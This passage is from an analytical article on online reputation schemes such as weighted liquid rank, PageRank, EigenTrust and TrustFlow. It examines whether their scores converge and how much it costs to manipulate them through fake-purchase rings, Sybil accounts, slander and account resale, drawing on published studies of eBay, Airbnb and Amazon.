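Retaliation would do more damage in a scheme with rater weights, because it would also reduce the influence of the buyers who complain. Suppose two buyers each deal with the same number of sellers, ten, two of whom are cheats. The first buyer reports both cheats, who rate him 0 in return, so his average is 0.8. The second praises everyone and averages 1.0. The scheme then gives the second buyer's ratings 25% more weight than the honest buyer's. Dishonest sellers can also give top ratings to their own fake buyers.

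Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted theirs, or until a deadline passes, prevents most of this. When RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, introduced such a rule in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, according to Bolton and colleagues. Airbnb tested the idea in a randomised experiment. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which the researchers attribute to less retaliation, while the share of guests' reviews with negative comments rose by 12%. More people also wrote reviews, because they were curious to see what the other side had written. But Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that these more honest reviews didn't reduce the presence of poor-quality listings.

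Even honest ratings of buyers might not be much use as weights, because most buyers would get the same rating. On eBay the buyer pays before the seller ships, so he has few chances to misbehave. In Hui and colleagues' data, only 1.2% of sellers' ratings were negative or neutral when the seller rated first and so had nothing to retaliate against. Nearly all buyers would therefore still have almost equal weights, which two-sided rating was supposed to change. The few low scores would mostly identify buyers who pay late, and those buyers may still describe accurately what they received.

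## Whether the scores settle

When participants rate one another, a scheme has to start from guessed scores, such as 0.5 for everyone, and work towards better ones. If the ratings then stay the same, do the scores stop changing, and do their final values depend on the first guess? If the ratings change, for example because an honest seller has started to cheat, how long do the scores take to reflect the change?

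PageRank and EigenTrust address whether scores settle when the calculation is repeated on one fixed set of ratings. Weighted liquid rank runs one more round of the calculation each day, but on new ratings, so it combines this problem with that of whether scores settle as the ratings change.

### How PageRank reaches a single answer

The PageRank score of page i is

r_i = (1 − a) × Σ_j (r_j / L_j) + a / N

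The sum runs over the pages j that link to page i. L_j is the number of links on page j, N is the number of pages, and the scores of all pages add up to 1. The constant a is the restart share, usually 0.15. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares the method to an idealised web surfer. The surfer follows a random link from the current page with probability 1 − a and jumps to a random page on the web with probability a. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

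*Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) uses a six-page web that shows why restarts are necessary. Page 1 links to pages 2 and 3, and page 3 links to pages 1, 2 and 5. Page 2 has no links, so the calculation treats it as linking to every page. Pages 4, 5 and 6 link only to one another. Without restarts, a surfer who reaches any of these three pages can never return to the other three, so pages 4, 5 and 6 end up with all the weight. With a restart share of 0.1, pages 1 to 3 keep 13% of the weight between them.

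Restarts also make the answer unique. Suppose we run the calculation twice on the same links, from different starting scores. The restart term is the same in both runs, so it cancels when we subtract one run's scores from the other's. The links can redistribute the remaining difference but can't increase its total, and each round also multiplies it by 1 − a. At a = 0.15, the total gap therefore shrinks by at least 15% per round. Both runs must approach the same scores, so there is only one solution. Mathematicians call a calculation with this property a contraction.

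The restart share also limits how long this takes. To reduce the gap by a factor of 10,000, the calculation needs at most 917 rounds at a = 0.01, 57 at a = 0.15 and 14 at a = 0.5. The limit doesn't depend on the number of pages. Brin and Page needed 52 rounds for a network of 322 million links, and about 45 for a network half that size. As Langville and Meyer explain, the actual speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how slowly the most persistent imbalance fades. Restarts keep this eigenvalue at or below 1 − a.

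A group of pages with no links to or from other pages gets exactly its share of the restarts. If it makes up 10% of all pages, it gets 10% of the total score, however its members link to one another. This is a weakness if anyone can add pages easily, because every new page gets its own share of restarts.

### EigenTrust with three participants

EigenTrust sends the restarts only to users whom the designers already trust:

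t_i = (1 − a) × Σ_j (c_ji × t_j) + a × p_i

Here t_i is user i's reputation score, c_ji is the share of user j's trust that goes to user i, and p_i is the share of restarts that goes to user i. To calculate c_ji, the scheme takes the number of good downloads j has had from i, minus the number of bad ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides this by the total of j's results for all users. With three pre-trusted users, each might have a p_i of 1/3 and everyone else 0. If a user trusts nobody, the scheme sends that user's trust to the pre-trusted users.

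Suppose there are three participants. A is pre-trusted and trusts only B, while B and C trust only each other. The table shows how their scores change when they start equal, first without restarts and then with restarts at a = 0.2.

| Round | A, B, C without restarts | A, B, C with restarts to A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.53, 0.27 |
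| 2 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.37, 0.43 |
| 3 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| 10 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.43, 0.37 |
| Limit | none | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |

Without restarts, A's score falls to zero in the first round, and B and C then swap scores forever. With restarts, the error in B's score shrinks by a fifth each round, and the scores of A, B and C approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, whatever their starting values.

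B and C get 80% of the total because A trusts B. If A had never dealt with B, A's trust would go to the pre-trusted users, and A is the only one. The only solution would then be 1 for A and 0 for B and C, however highly B and C rated each other. If the designers had pre-trusted B instead of A, the scores would be 0 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.44 for C. The restart makes the starting scores irrelevant, but the result now depends on which users the designers pre-trust.

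A larger restart share speeds up the calculation and gives the ratings less influence. If the restart share a is 0.5 and all restarts go to A, A's score is 0.5 even though no other participant trusts A.

Restarts guarantee convergence whenever a is greater than zero, which is all the contraction argument requires. Kamvar and colleagues attribute the guarantee to restarts making every user reachable from every other. That isn't quite right when only a few users receive restarts, because an account that nobody trusts and that receives no restarts can't be reached.

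In their 2003 simulation of 1,000 users, the scores stopped changing noticeably in fewer than ten rounds. This is much faster than the worst case for a small restart share, though they don't list the value of a among their settings. A program that stops when the scores change little between rounds may stop too early, because at a = 0.15 the remaining error can be up to 5.7 times the last change.

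Kamvar and colleagues also tested whether the scores helped users avoid bad files. They simulated 63 honest users, three of them pre-trusted, and added cheats who served only bad files and praised one another in a ring. When cheats made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad if users chose sources at random, and about 10% if they chose with probability proportional to score. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%, since about 5% of downloads were bad even without cheats. Without pre-trusted users, the cheats raised their scores considerably by praising one another.

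### A version for AI agents

An AI agent may be excellent at medical questions and poor at programming. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, extends PageRank to this case by giving each agent a list of 384 numbers in place of a single score. The direction of the list, if we picture it as an arrow, represents what the agent is good at, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has. The update is

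new R_j = 0.85 × Σ_i (w_ij × f(R_i, e_ij)) + 0.15 × T_j + X_j

R_i is the reputation of agent i, and w_ij is the share of i's interactions that went to j, with extra weight for paid work. The list e_ij describes what the interaction was about. The filter f uses this list to limit the reputation i passes on, so that a reputation in medicine counts for little in a programming job. T_j is a restart based on j's published content, and X_j is credit from outside the network.

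Seliuchenko proves that this converges to a single answer if f never moves two reputations further apart. The argument is the same as for PageRank, with differences shrinking by at least 15% each round. The printed proof assumes that the shares arriving at each agent add up to at most 1, but the method ensures this only for the shares leaving each agent. Adding up the differences over all agents, instead of considering each agent separately, repairs the proof.

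But one of the five filters doesn't meet the condition. It multiplies an agent's whole reputation by how closely that reputation matches the subject of the interaction. With two numbers per agent instead of 384, the reputations (1, 1) and (2, 1) are a distance of 1 apart. For an interaction with the subject (1, 0), the filter turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (1.79, 0.89), which are 1.10 apart. The filter can stretch a distance by at most a factor of about 1.155. Multiplied by 0.85, this gives 0.98, so the scores still converge, but the proof would no longer cover this filter if agents passed on 90% of their reputation instead of 85%.

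In tests with 50 agents, the scores settled within 4 to 12 rounds. The paper's formula gives a limit of 57 rounds for these settings, but its text gives about 11.

TrustFlow can also subtract reputation when agents report spam or harmful behaviour. Seliuchenko proves that the scores converge if 0.85 × (1 + β) is less than 1, where β is the strength of these complaints. At β = 0.15 the product is 0.9775, so the proof still applies, but the upper limit on the number of rounds rises from 57 to 405. At β = 0.2 the proof no longer applies.

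Fast convergence didn't make the results more accurate. Seliuchenko ran ten search queries and checked whether the top five agents for each worked in the right field. One filter converged in 4 rounds and another in 12, but each had 36 correct results out of 50.

### How quickly scores follow changing ratings

Weighted liquid rank has no restart and doesn't need one for its scores to settle in a market where buyers don't sell. As long as the buyers' weights stay constant, the same ratings produce the same period update P_i each period. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the distance between a seller's score and P_i is multiplied by C, the conservatism, each period, so after n periods a fraction C^n of the original distance remains.

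A low C makes scores respond quickly to changes, but it also makes them more sensitive to random variation. If a seller's daily updates vary randomly around a steady average, his score will vary too, though less. The next table shows both effects, assuming that the random variation is independent from day to day and that the cheating seller's updates drop to 0.

| C | Periods to halve an error | Periods for a seller at 0.9 who starts cheating to fall below 0.4 | Share of random variation left in the score |
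|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 8 | 23% |

With a running average, as in the 2018 design, halving an error in a score takes as long as the account has already existed. A seller with a perfect first year could cheat everyone for another year before his score fell to 0.5.

Rater weighting adds a further delay. Suppose a seller's whole score depends on praise from one rater, who also sells and has just started to cheat. Both have a score of 1, the rater's updates drop to 0, and the highest total in the market stays the same. In the sum form at C = 0.5, the rater's score halves in one period, but the seller's takes three. At C = 0.9, the rater's score takes seven periods to halve and the seller's takes 17. The seller's update falls only as the rater's score does, and the seller's score then lags behind the update. In the ratio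 form, the seller's score doesn't fall at all, because the weight of a single rater cancels out.

### How one group can drive another to zero

With rater weighting, the sum form of weighted liquid rank works like PageRank without restarts, except that a rater gives full weight to every rating instead of dividing a fixed amount among them, as a web page does with its links. A group that trades more therefore creates more reputation.

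Suppose two groups of companies each trade only among themselves. Everyone always gives perfect ratings and starts with a score of 1. Each company in the first group receives $60 a day, and each in the second receives $50. On the first day, the second group's update is 50/60 = 0.83. At C = 0.5, their scores fall to 0.92. The next day, their ratings of one another count for less, so their totals fall and their scores drop to 0.84. Their scores are below 0.4 after 11 days and at 0.07 after 30, even though every rating they received was perfect.

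This procedure is a form of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by the same table until the list approaches the pattern that grows fastest, called the dominant eigenvector. Here the first group's scores grow by a factor of 60 per round before normalisation and the second group's by 50, so the first group's scores eventually dominate. Conservatism only slows this down. At C = 0.9, the second group's scores take 41 days to halve instead of eight. Full-range normalisation speeds it up, because it gives the lower group an update of 0 on the first day.

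A little trade between the groups prevents the collapse. If each company in the second group also receives $1 a day from the first, and the first group's receipts stay at $60, the second group's scores settle at 0.1. With $5 a day, they settle at 0.5. If the groups don't trade with each other and both receive $60, any initial difference between their scores remains.

*Modeling User Reputation in Online Social Networks* (2019) uses a different model of a similar process. Reputation grows through interactions and fades at a constant rate, and the raw scores can settle only if that rate exactly equals one of the network's eigenvalues. Dividing every score by the highest one lets the scores settle without this match, but they then show only how each person compares with the highest scorer.

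A process like this may have contributed to the skewed scores that Kolonin and colleagues reported in 2018, when a few members had very high scores and nearly everyone else had zero. But the formula they printed is the ratio form, which wouldn't usually produce that pattern, because an account with only positive votes would get the same high update whether it had ten votes or ten thousand. The skew looks more like the result of adding votes up, so the program may have differed from the formula. Popular members also get far more votes than others, which would skew the totals even without rater weighting.

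The logarithm they introduced as a remedy spreads out the numbers and can also stop scores from falling to zero. If we apply it to each company's total in the example, with receipts of $60 and $50, the second group's scores settle at 0.94. As a company's total shrinks, its logarithm shrinks much more slowly, so the fall eventually stops.

### Two camps that reject each other

In the ratio form, each update is an average, so a group can't gain simply by trading more within its own ranks. Its scores can still depend on the starting point. Suppose a community has two camps. Everyone rates members of their own camp 1 and members of the other camp 0, and every member receives ratings from both camps. If x and y are the two camps' scores and both pay the same amounts, the updates, before normalisation, are

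x / (x + y) and y / (x + y)

If the scores add up to 1, the update leaves each score unchanged. A community whose two camps start at 0.5 and 0.5 stays there, and so does one whose camps start at 0.9 and 0.1. The ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second, newcomers would see one camp as highly reputable and the other as nearly worthless.

Now suppose that the first camp accounts for 60% of the payments each member receives and the second for 40%. The first camp's update becomes 0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4y), whichever camp is honest. At C = 0, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84 in four periods and continues towards 1, while the other camp's falls towards 0. Even if the first camp started at 0.1 and the second at 0.9, the first would be ahead after six periods. At C = 0.5, the same change takes about twice as long.

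Total rejection is an extreme case. If each camp gives the other 0.5 instead of 0 and the payments are equal, both camps settle at 0.75 whatever their starting scores. With payments of 60 to 40, they settle at 0.82 and 0.68. Some mutual recognition can therefore stop the final scores from depending on the starting scores, and it also protects the camp that spends less.

The outside scores in Znidar and Kolonin's 2026 version can have the same effect as a restart. Suppose the two camps have equal payments and outside scores make up 20% of each participant's total, as in their example. The first camp has passed an identity check and has an outside score of 1, while the second has the default of 0.5. Whatever the starting scores, the totals approach 0.73 and 0.37, exactly the two-to-one ratio of the outside scores. The camps' ratings cancel out, so the identity check decides their relative standing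 even though its nominal weight is only 20%. If both camps have an outside score of 0.5 but payments are split 60 to 40, the smaller camp settles at 0.24 instead of falling to zero.

These examples don't prove that the 2026 version always settles. Znidar and Kolonin leave convergence and stability to future work, and nobody seems to have published a proof since. Their simulated example follows only one account and doesn't test different starting scores for its raters.

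The denominator of the ratio form makes it difficult to prove convergence in general. Saúde, Boratto and colleagues (2020) discuss the same difficulty in *A Robust Reputation-based Group Ranking System and its Resistance to Bribery*, for schemes that give more weight to raters who agree with others. An earlier scheme multiplied each rating by the rater's weight but then divided by the number of raters, not by the sum of their weights. This made convergence easier to prove, but in one example where all three users gave a product one star, the lowest possible rating, the scheme gave it between 0.81 and 0.98 stars, depending on a setting. Saúde and colleagues therefore use a true weighted average and prove separately that it converges.

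Their proof, like those for PageRank and EigenTrust, depends on limiting how strongly today's scores affect tomorrow's. Such a limit can also weaken the weighting. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) also gives more weight to raters who agree with the emerging scores, and its method converges to a single answer if a constant in the weights is large enough to keep them from becoming negative. But as the constant grows, the raters' weights become more alike and the result approaches a plain average. Neither proof applies to weighted liquid rank, where a rater's weight comes from the ratings he receives and not from agreement with others.

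### When settled scores are wrong

A scheme can reach the same scores every time even if those scores are inaccurate. To show that the scores will be accurate, its designers have to assume something about the raters.

*Deliberative Curation*, the June 2026 protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, makes this assumption openly. Agents vote on whether to accept an entry, and their votes count in proportion to their reputations. An agent gains reputation when its vote matches the outcome and loses reputation when it doesn't. If honest agents hold most of the voting weight, they decide the outcomes, so their reputations rise and so does their voting weight. The same rule rewards dishonest agents if they hold most of the weight. *Deliberative Curation* calls its own argument circular, and says that it shows how an honest majority can sustain itself but not how a community without one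 could gain one.

The paper also reports a simulation in which only 25 of the 100 agents were honest. With reputation weights, 80.7% of the accepted entries were good, compared with 73.8% without them. This is a clear benefit, but the other 75 agents weren't united against the honest ones. Only 20 were malicious from the start. Ten approved everything, ten copied the voter with the highest reputation, ten had technical faults, and the rest exploited the rules or turned hostile after building up trust. The honest agents were the largest group, and the protocol gives every agent the same initial reputation. A harder test would give the malicious agents most of the voting weight at the start.

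The starting scores can matter even more when they affect how people behave. *A Model of a Network Community with a Decentralized Reputation-Based Peer Control* (Olifer, 2017) describes a community whose members submit documents, some of them fake. Three reviewers judge each document by majority vote, and members with higher reputations are more likely to be reviewers. An author's reputation rises one step if the reviewers accept the document as authentic and falls one step if they don't. Olifer assumes that members with higher reputations submit fewer fakes and make better judgements.

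In one setting, a reviewer's chance of being right is the square of his reputation, on a scale with steps of 0.1. If everyone starts at 0.6, reviewers are right 36% of the time at first. Wrong verdicts lower the reputations of honest authors, which in this model makes them worse reviewers, and the community settles with only 7% of verdicts correct. If everyone starts at 0.7, all verdicts are eventually correct. With steps of 0.05, a start of 0.65 still leads to the bad outcome and 0.7 to the good one. The step size alone can change the result, since with steps of 0.2 even a start of 0.6 leads to the good outcome.

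The model probably exaggerates the danger, because a lower score doesn't usually make an honest person a worse judge. But scores can affect later ratings in more ordinary ways. In the EigenTrust simulation with twenty honest users, for example, the scores determined whom users downloaded from next, and so who was rated next.

An operator can test for the simpler kind of dependence by recalculating the scores from the same recorded ratings, using several sets of starting scores. If the rankings still differ after many periods, the ratings alone don't determine them. This test would miss the problem in Olifer's community, because the recorded verdicts already depend on the scores its members had at the time.

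## How scores are manipulated and what it costs

The sum form gives each seller a total of Σ_j (F_ij × Q_ij × R_j(t−1)), so a cheat can tamper with the ratings (F), the payments (Q) or the raters' scores (R). A cheat can also exploit the default score and the way old scores carry over into new ones.

| Attack | What it exploits |
|---|---|
| Fake purchases within a ring of accounts | The payment Q_ij, which counts in full even if the money comes back |
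| Many new accounts | The default score R_d, which gives every new account some weight as a rater |
| False bad ratings | The rating F_ij, which the rater chooses freely |
| Good conduct followed by fraud | The conservatism C, which keeps part of the old score alive during the fraud |
| Re-entry under a new name | R_d, this time as the seller's own score |
| Purchase of a reputable account | The stored score R_i(t−1), which stays with the account when the owner changes |

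### The price of a ring

Suppose an honest seller makes 1,000 sales at $10 each in one period. His mean rating is 0.75 and his raters' scores average 0.5, so his total is 1,000 × 10 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 3,750.

A cheat can reach the same total with a few new accounts that buy from him and give perfect ratings. If the default score is 0.5, he needs 3,750 / 0.5 = $7,500 of fake purchases. He can make them with only $100 by passing it through these accounts 75 times. If the market charges 2% on each sale, the fraud costs him $150, plus 12 cents for each account.

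The honest seller paid $200 in fees for the same total. The ring paid less because all its ratings were perfect. A 10% fee would raise the ring's cost to $750 and the honest seller's to $1,000. Fees therefore burden honest sellers at least as much as cheats, and they help only if they make the fraud unprofitable.

Kolonin and colleagues didn't include such fees in their February 2019 simulations and left them to future work.

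More generally, if a share L of every fake payment is lost for good, a ring that gives perfect ratings can reach a total T at a cost of

L × T / R

where R is the average score of the ring's raters. L includes the market's fee, taxes, the cost of anything the seller really has to deliver, and any money he can expect to forfeit. If L is zero, the attack is free however large T is. Payment weighting therefore protects a market only as far as people lose money when they pay themselves.

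If the market detects 10% of circular payments and makes the ring forfeit them, L rises from 2% to 12% and the ring's cost rises from $150 to $900. But if the market also seizes 0.5% of honest payments by mistake, the honest seller loses $50 on his $10,000 of sales.

In the ratio form, a cheat with no real customers needs only one small fake payment to get a good update, but a cheat with real victims has to outweigh their complaints. If the victims and the fake buyers have equal scores, he needs s / (1 − s) dollars of fake purchases for every dollar he steals to hold his update at s. If the market charges a fee f on both kinds of sale, he pays f / (1 − s) in fees per stolen dollar, which is 8 cents with a 2% fee and s at 0.75. At that s, the fraud stops being profitable only when the fee reaches 25%. If he accepts an update of 0.4, the fee would have to reach 60%.

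In the sum form, complaints don't raise the cheat's costs unless the market uses downrating. Without downrating, the cheat pays $150 each period, whether he robs one customer or a thousand.

Averaging repeated purchases between the same two accounts hardly changes the cost of cheating either. If ten fake buyers each make 75 purchases of $10, averaging cuts what they add to the total from 3,750 to 50. But the cheat can have each buyer make one $750 purchase instead. The fees are still $150, though he needs $750 in hand rather than $100. He could also use 750 accounts that each spend $10, which adds $90 for the accounts. Honest regular customers can't adapt like this, since they buy what they need when they need it.

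If a scheme ignores payments, the cheat needs only accounts. The honest seller's total is then 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 375, and 750 new accounts can match it for $90. Lowering the default score to 0.05 raises the number needed to 7,500 accounts and the cost to $900, but only if the honest raters have earned their 0.5. Where nobody rates buyers, honest raters are at the default too, so lowering it reduces both totals equally. Where buyers do earn scores, a low default also means that complaints from honest newcomers carry little weight.

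### What fake reviews cost on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon run a version of the ring with real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products, using research assistants who joined the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. The recruit buys the product at full price and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24.

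Amazon correctly labels these reviews "verified purchase". The sellers also accept only reviewers with a history of reviews, so giving more weight to older accounts or bigger spenders probably wouldn't stop them.

He and colleagues' formula puts the cost of a fake review at about $19 for a $25 product that costs $15 to make. This covers the $15 product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. The seller recovers the cost with 2.4 extra sales to real customers, but would need 8.1 if the product cost $20 to make, so fake reviews are more profitable for cheaply made goods with high margins.

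A seller of automated services may not have to produce anything for a fake order. If the only cost is a 2% fee on each order, the profit from one real sale pays for 49 fake ones at the same price. The Amazon figures are therefore probably much higher than what manipulation would cost in a market for AI services.

After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, though the rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales also rose, but advertising or price cuts could explain some of the increase, so the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions didn't get the usual boost, and comparing them with other products that had fake reviews showed that the manipulation itself raised sales. Once sellers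 stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many customers had been misled.

Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared. The average recruiting campaign lasted 23 days. A market that punished such sellers by confiscating a stake would have to hold every seller's money, including that of honest sellers, for months after each sale.

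Polymarket, where people bet on future events, provides further evidence. Columbia researchers looked for groups of accounts that traded almost entirely with one another, a sign of wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity). They estimated that wash trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the exchange had charged no transaction fees and let users register their own accounts. The traders may have been hoping for free tokens rather than a better reputation, and trading patterns can't prove who owns an account. Still, people seem to have traded with themselves on a large scale when it cost almost nothing.

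### Inflated accounts as raters

Rater weighting makes a successful attack cheaper to repeat. Suppose eight accounts form a ring in which each buys from the next, about the size of the rings in Kolonin and colleagues' second 2019 simulation. If the honest seller with a total of 3,750 leads the market, an account that matches his total gets an update of 1. The table shows what each account must spend to match that total every period, at C = 0.5 and before the final rescaling.

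| Period | Score of the ring's raters | Fake purchases per account | Fee at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $7,500 | $150 |
| 2 | 0.75 | $5,000 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.875 | $4,286 | $86 |
| Limit | 1 | $3,750 | $75 |

The honest buyers stay at 0.5 throughout because nobody rates them. In an ordinary marketplace, rater weighting therefore makes this attack more effective, since it doubles the weight of cheats who pose as both buyers and sellers but leaves the weight of honest buyers unchanged.

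The ring can then charge sellers for its ratings. An account with a score of 1 that spends $10 and gives a perfect rating adds 10 to a seller's total, while the average honest customer in the example adds 3.75. If the seller secretly returns the money, the transaction costs only 20 cents in fees.

In the ratio form, two accounts can raise each other's reputations at almost no cost. If they pay each other one cent per period and give each other perfect ratings, both reach a reputation of 0.97 after four periods at C = 0.5. They can then outweigh complaints from buyers whose reputation is 0.5 with about half as much money as before.

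A market could cap every rater's weight at the default score. This would keep the ring's price at $150, but it would also remove the extra influence of experienced honest raters, which was the reason for weighting raters. Letting scores decay over time is a milder remedy. A ring that stops paying soon loses its advantage, but so do honest participants who trade only occasionally.

### False bad ratings

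A seller who buys his own goods to post fake praise gets his money back, minus the marketplace's fee, but one who buys from a rival to post a complaint doesn't. Sherry He and colleagues give this as a reason why sellers on Amazon are unlikely to buy bad reviews of competing products. With a 2% fee, fake praise on $100 of purchases costs $2, while fake complaints on $100 of purchases cost $100, less whatever the goods are worth to the attacker.

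Payment weighting therefore protects established sellers quite well against slander. In the ratio form, an attacker would have to spend more than $8,750 with the honest seller in the example to push the seller's update below 0.4, assuming the attacker's accounts have the same average score as the other raters. A beginner is much more vulnerable. If he has made one $10 sale and received a perfect rating, a rival can push his update below 0.4 with a $16 purchase.

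If a market refunds dissatisfied buyers and keeps their ratings, a rival can buy from a seller and leave a false bad rating at almost no cost. If the market instead deletes the ratings of refunded buyers, a dishonest seller can protect his score by refunding the few victims who complain loudly.

Because the sum form measures every seller against the market leader, a cheat can harm a rival more easily by becoming the leader. A ring with a total above 9,375 pushes the honest seller's update below 0.4 without rating him, and every smaller seller falls below 0.4 as well. This takes $18,750 in circular payments and $375 in fees.

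Taking logarithms of the totals before dividing prevents most of this damage. The honest seller's update would fall only to log10(3,751) / log10(9,376) = 0.90. But logarithms also make moderately good scores very cheap to buy. Without the attack, a ring that pays $15 in fees for a total of 375, a tenth of the leader's, gets 0.72 instead of 0.1.

### Good conduct followed by fraud

A seller can also earn a good score honestly and then cheat. Kerr and Cohen tested planned attacks of this kind and showed how profitable they can be. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, argue that some eBay sellers first build up favourable feedback by buying things, and find their data broadly consistent with this. A scheme that keeps a single score for buying and selling is open to the same trick, because prompt payment for cheap goods is weak evidence of how someone will handle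 expensive orders.

A higher C makes a good score more expensive to buy, but it also lets a cheater use that score for longer. A newcomer at 0.5 who gets perfect updates reaches 0.9 in three periods at C = 0.5, but needs 16 periods at C = 0.9. If he buys those updates through a ring at $150 each, he pays $2,400 at the higher C instead of $450. He can then cheat for eight periods instead of two before he falls below 0.4. Honest newcomers also have to wait 16 periods at the higher C.

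A cheat can avoid this wait by buying an account. An honest seller who is leaving the market no longer needs his good score, so he may sell it for less than it would cost to build a new one. Decay eventually makes abandoned accounts worthless, but a seller who plans his exit can hand over the password on his last day of business. The market could reset the score whenever it detects a change of owner, but this would penalise people who sell a genuine business with its staff and methods intact, and cheats would not report the change.

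### Where newcomers should start

Any seller whose score is below R_d gains by opening a new account, unless the account costs more than the higher score is worth to him. Suppose buyers ignore sellers who score below 0.4, and a seller cheats every buyer from his first day. The table shows how many days each new account lasts if all its updates are 0.

| Default score R_d | C = 0.1 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.9 |
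|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

If a new account costs 12 cents, even one day is enough for an attacker. A default score of 0.1 stops the attacker but also shuts out every honest newcomer.

In February 2019, Kolonin and colleagues recommended a default score of 0.9 and a C of 0.1. Under those settings, even a typical honest seller in the semi-healthy market would have gained by starting again, because his score of 0.65 was below the default. In their second study that year, they preferred 0.5 for both settings. They concluded that a low default slightly reduces losses to fraud but makes the ranking of honest sellers less fair.

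Their results support this only in the healthy market. At C = 0.5, the loss there was 0.03% with a default of 0.1 and 0.04% with a default of 0.5. The correlation between honest sellers' scores and their quality was 0.75 with the lower default and 0.92 with the higher one. In the unhealthy market, the loss was 1.32% with the lower default and 0.08% with the higher one. Without any reputation system, the loss was 0.06%.

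This is probably because a low default holds back only sellers who depend on strangers for their first sales. An honest newcomer who starts at 0.1 has to wait for customers, while a cheat can supply his own and raise his score above the newcomer's. But no one joined or rejoined the simulation after it started, so it can't show how the default affects cheats who change names.

Honest newcomers might not be distrusted for long. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability. But a newcomer whom buyers ignore never reaches 25 transactions, and a ring of colluding accounts can fake that many quickly.

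Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much suspicion of newcomers is unavoidable. In their model, players are randomly paired in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, he gets 2 and his partner loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. A share α of the players leaves after every round, and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take new names for free. Players also occasionally make mistakes.

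If players can't change names, almost everyone cooperates, because players refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape this punishment. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. The established players do this just often enough that the dues cancel what someone would gain by cheating and changing his name. With α at 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, the formula in the paper gives about 58% of such meetings. The average payoff per round in a large population with few mistakes is

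1 − α / (2 − α)

or 0.947 at α = 0.1, compared with 1 for full cooperation. At α = 0.2 it falls to 0.889. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. An established player must always have noticeably more to lose than a newcomer, or he would cheat and start again. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer, the genuine one has to pay too.

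The loss is about half of one round's payoff over a player's whole stay, which may look small. In the model, an established player gains when he cheats a newcomer, so the newcomer's dues at least go to someone. A low default score can be more wasteful, because if buyers ignore a good new seller, he loses the sale and they lose a good supplier. An introductory discount would be closer to the model's dues, since the buyer gets what the newcomer gives up.

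The proof also assumes that the recorded history is true. In a market with fake purchases, a cheat can become established by trading with himself, paying only the fees. Making newcomers wait or accept worse terms deters re-entry only if they have to deal with strangers to become established.

An entry fee for each name is simpler, but the right amount is hard to find. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and cheating a cooperative partner gains 1 extra point. If a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player, the fee must be at least $100 to deter the rich. A poor player can expect only 10 points from his whole stay, so he wouldn't join. If the fee were instead a deposit that only cheaters lost, honest players would still have to raise the money, and someone would have to decide who had cheated.

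Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then uses a cryptographic technique, the blind signature, to certify the pseudonym without learning which one it is. Because a cheat can't get a second pseudonym with the same identity, people can treat newcomers who have one well, and almost full cooperation becomes possible again. However, honest users have to prove their identity to the intermediary, and a cheat could still get more pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities.

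## Designs that limit what fake accounts can gain

Some designs let people open as many accounts as they like but try to make the extra ones worthless, rather than using identity checks to stop one person from having many. Ideally, these designs come with a proof that they resist every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares most of the field to cryptography before it had a theory. Many operators rely on keeping their formulas secret, avoiding high stakes, or using outside information about who is malicious. Weighted liquid rank can't rely on secrecy because its formula and code are public.

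### Why treating every account alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that symmetric reputation functions, a large class of schemes, can't give such a guarantee. According to Traupman, a function is symmetric if relabeling the accounts leaves the reputations unchanged, so only the pattern of ratings matters, not whose they are.

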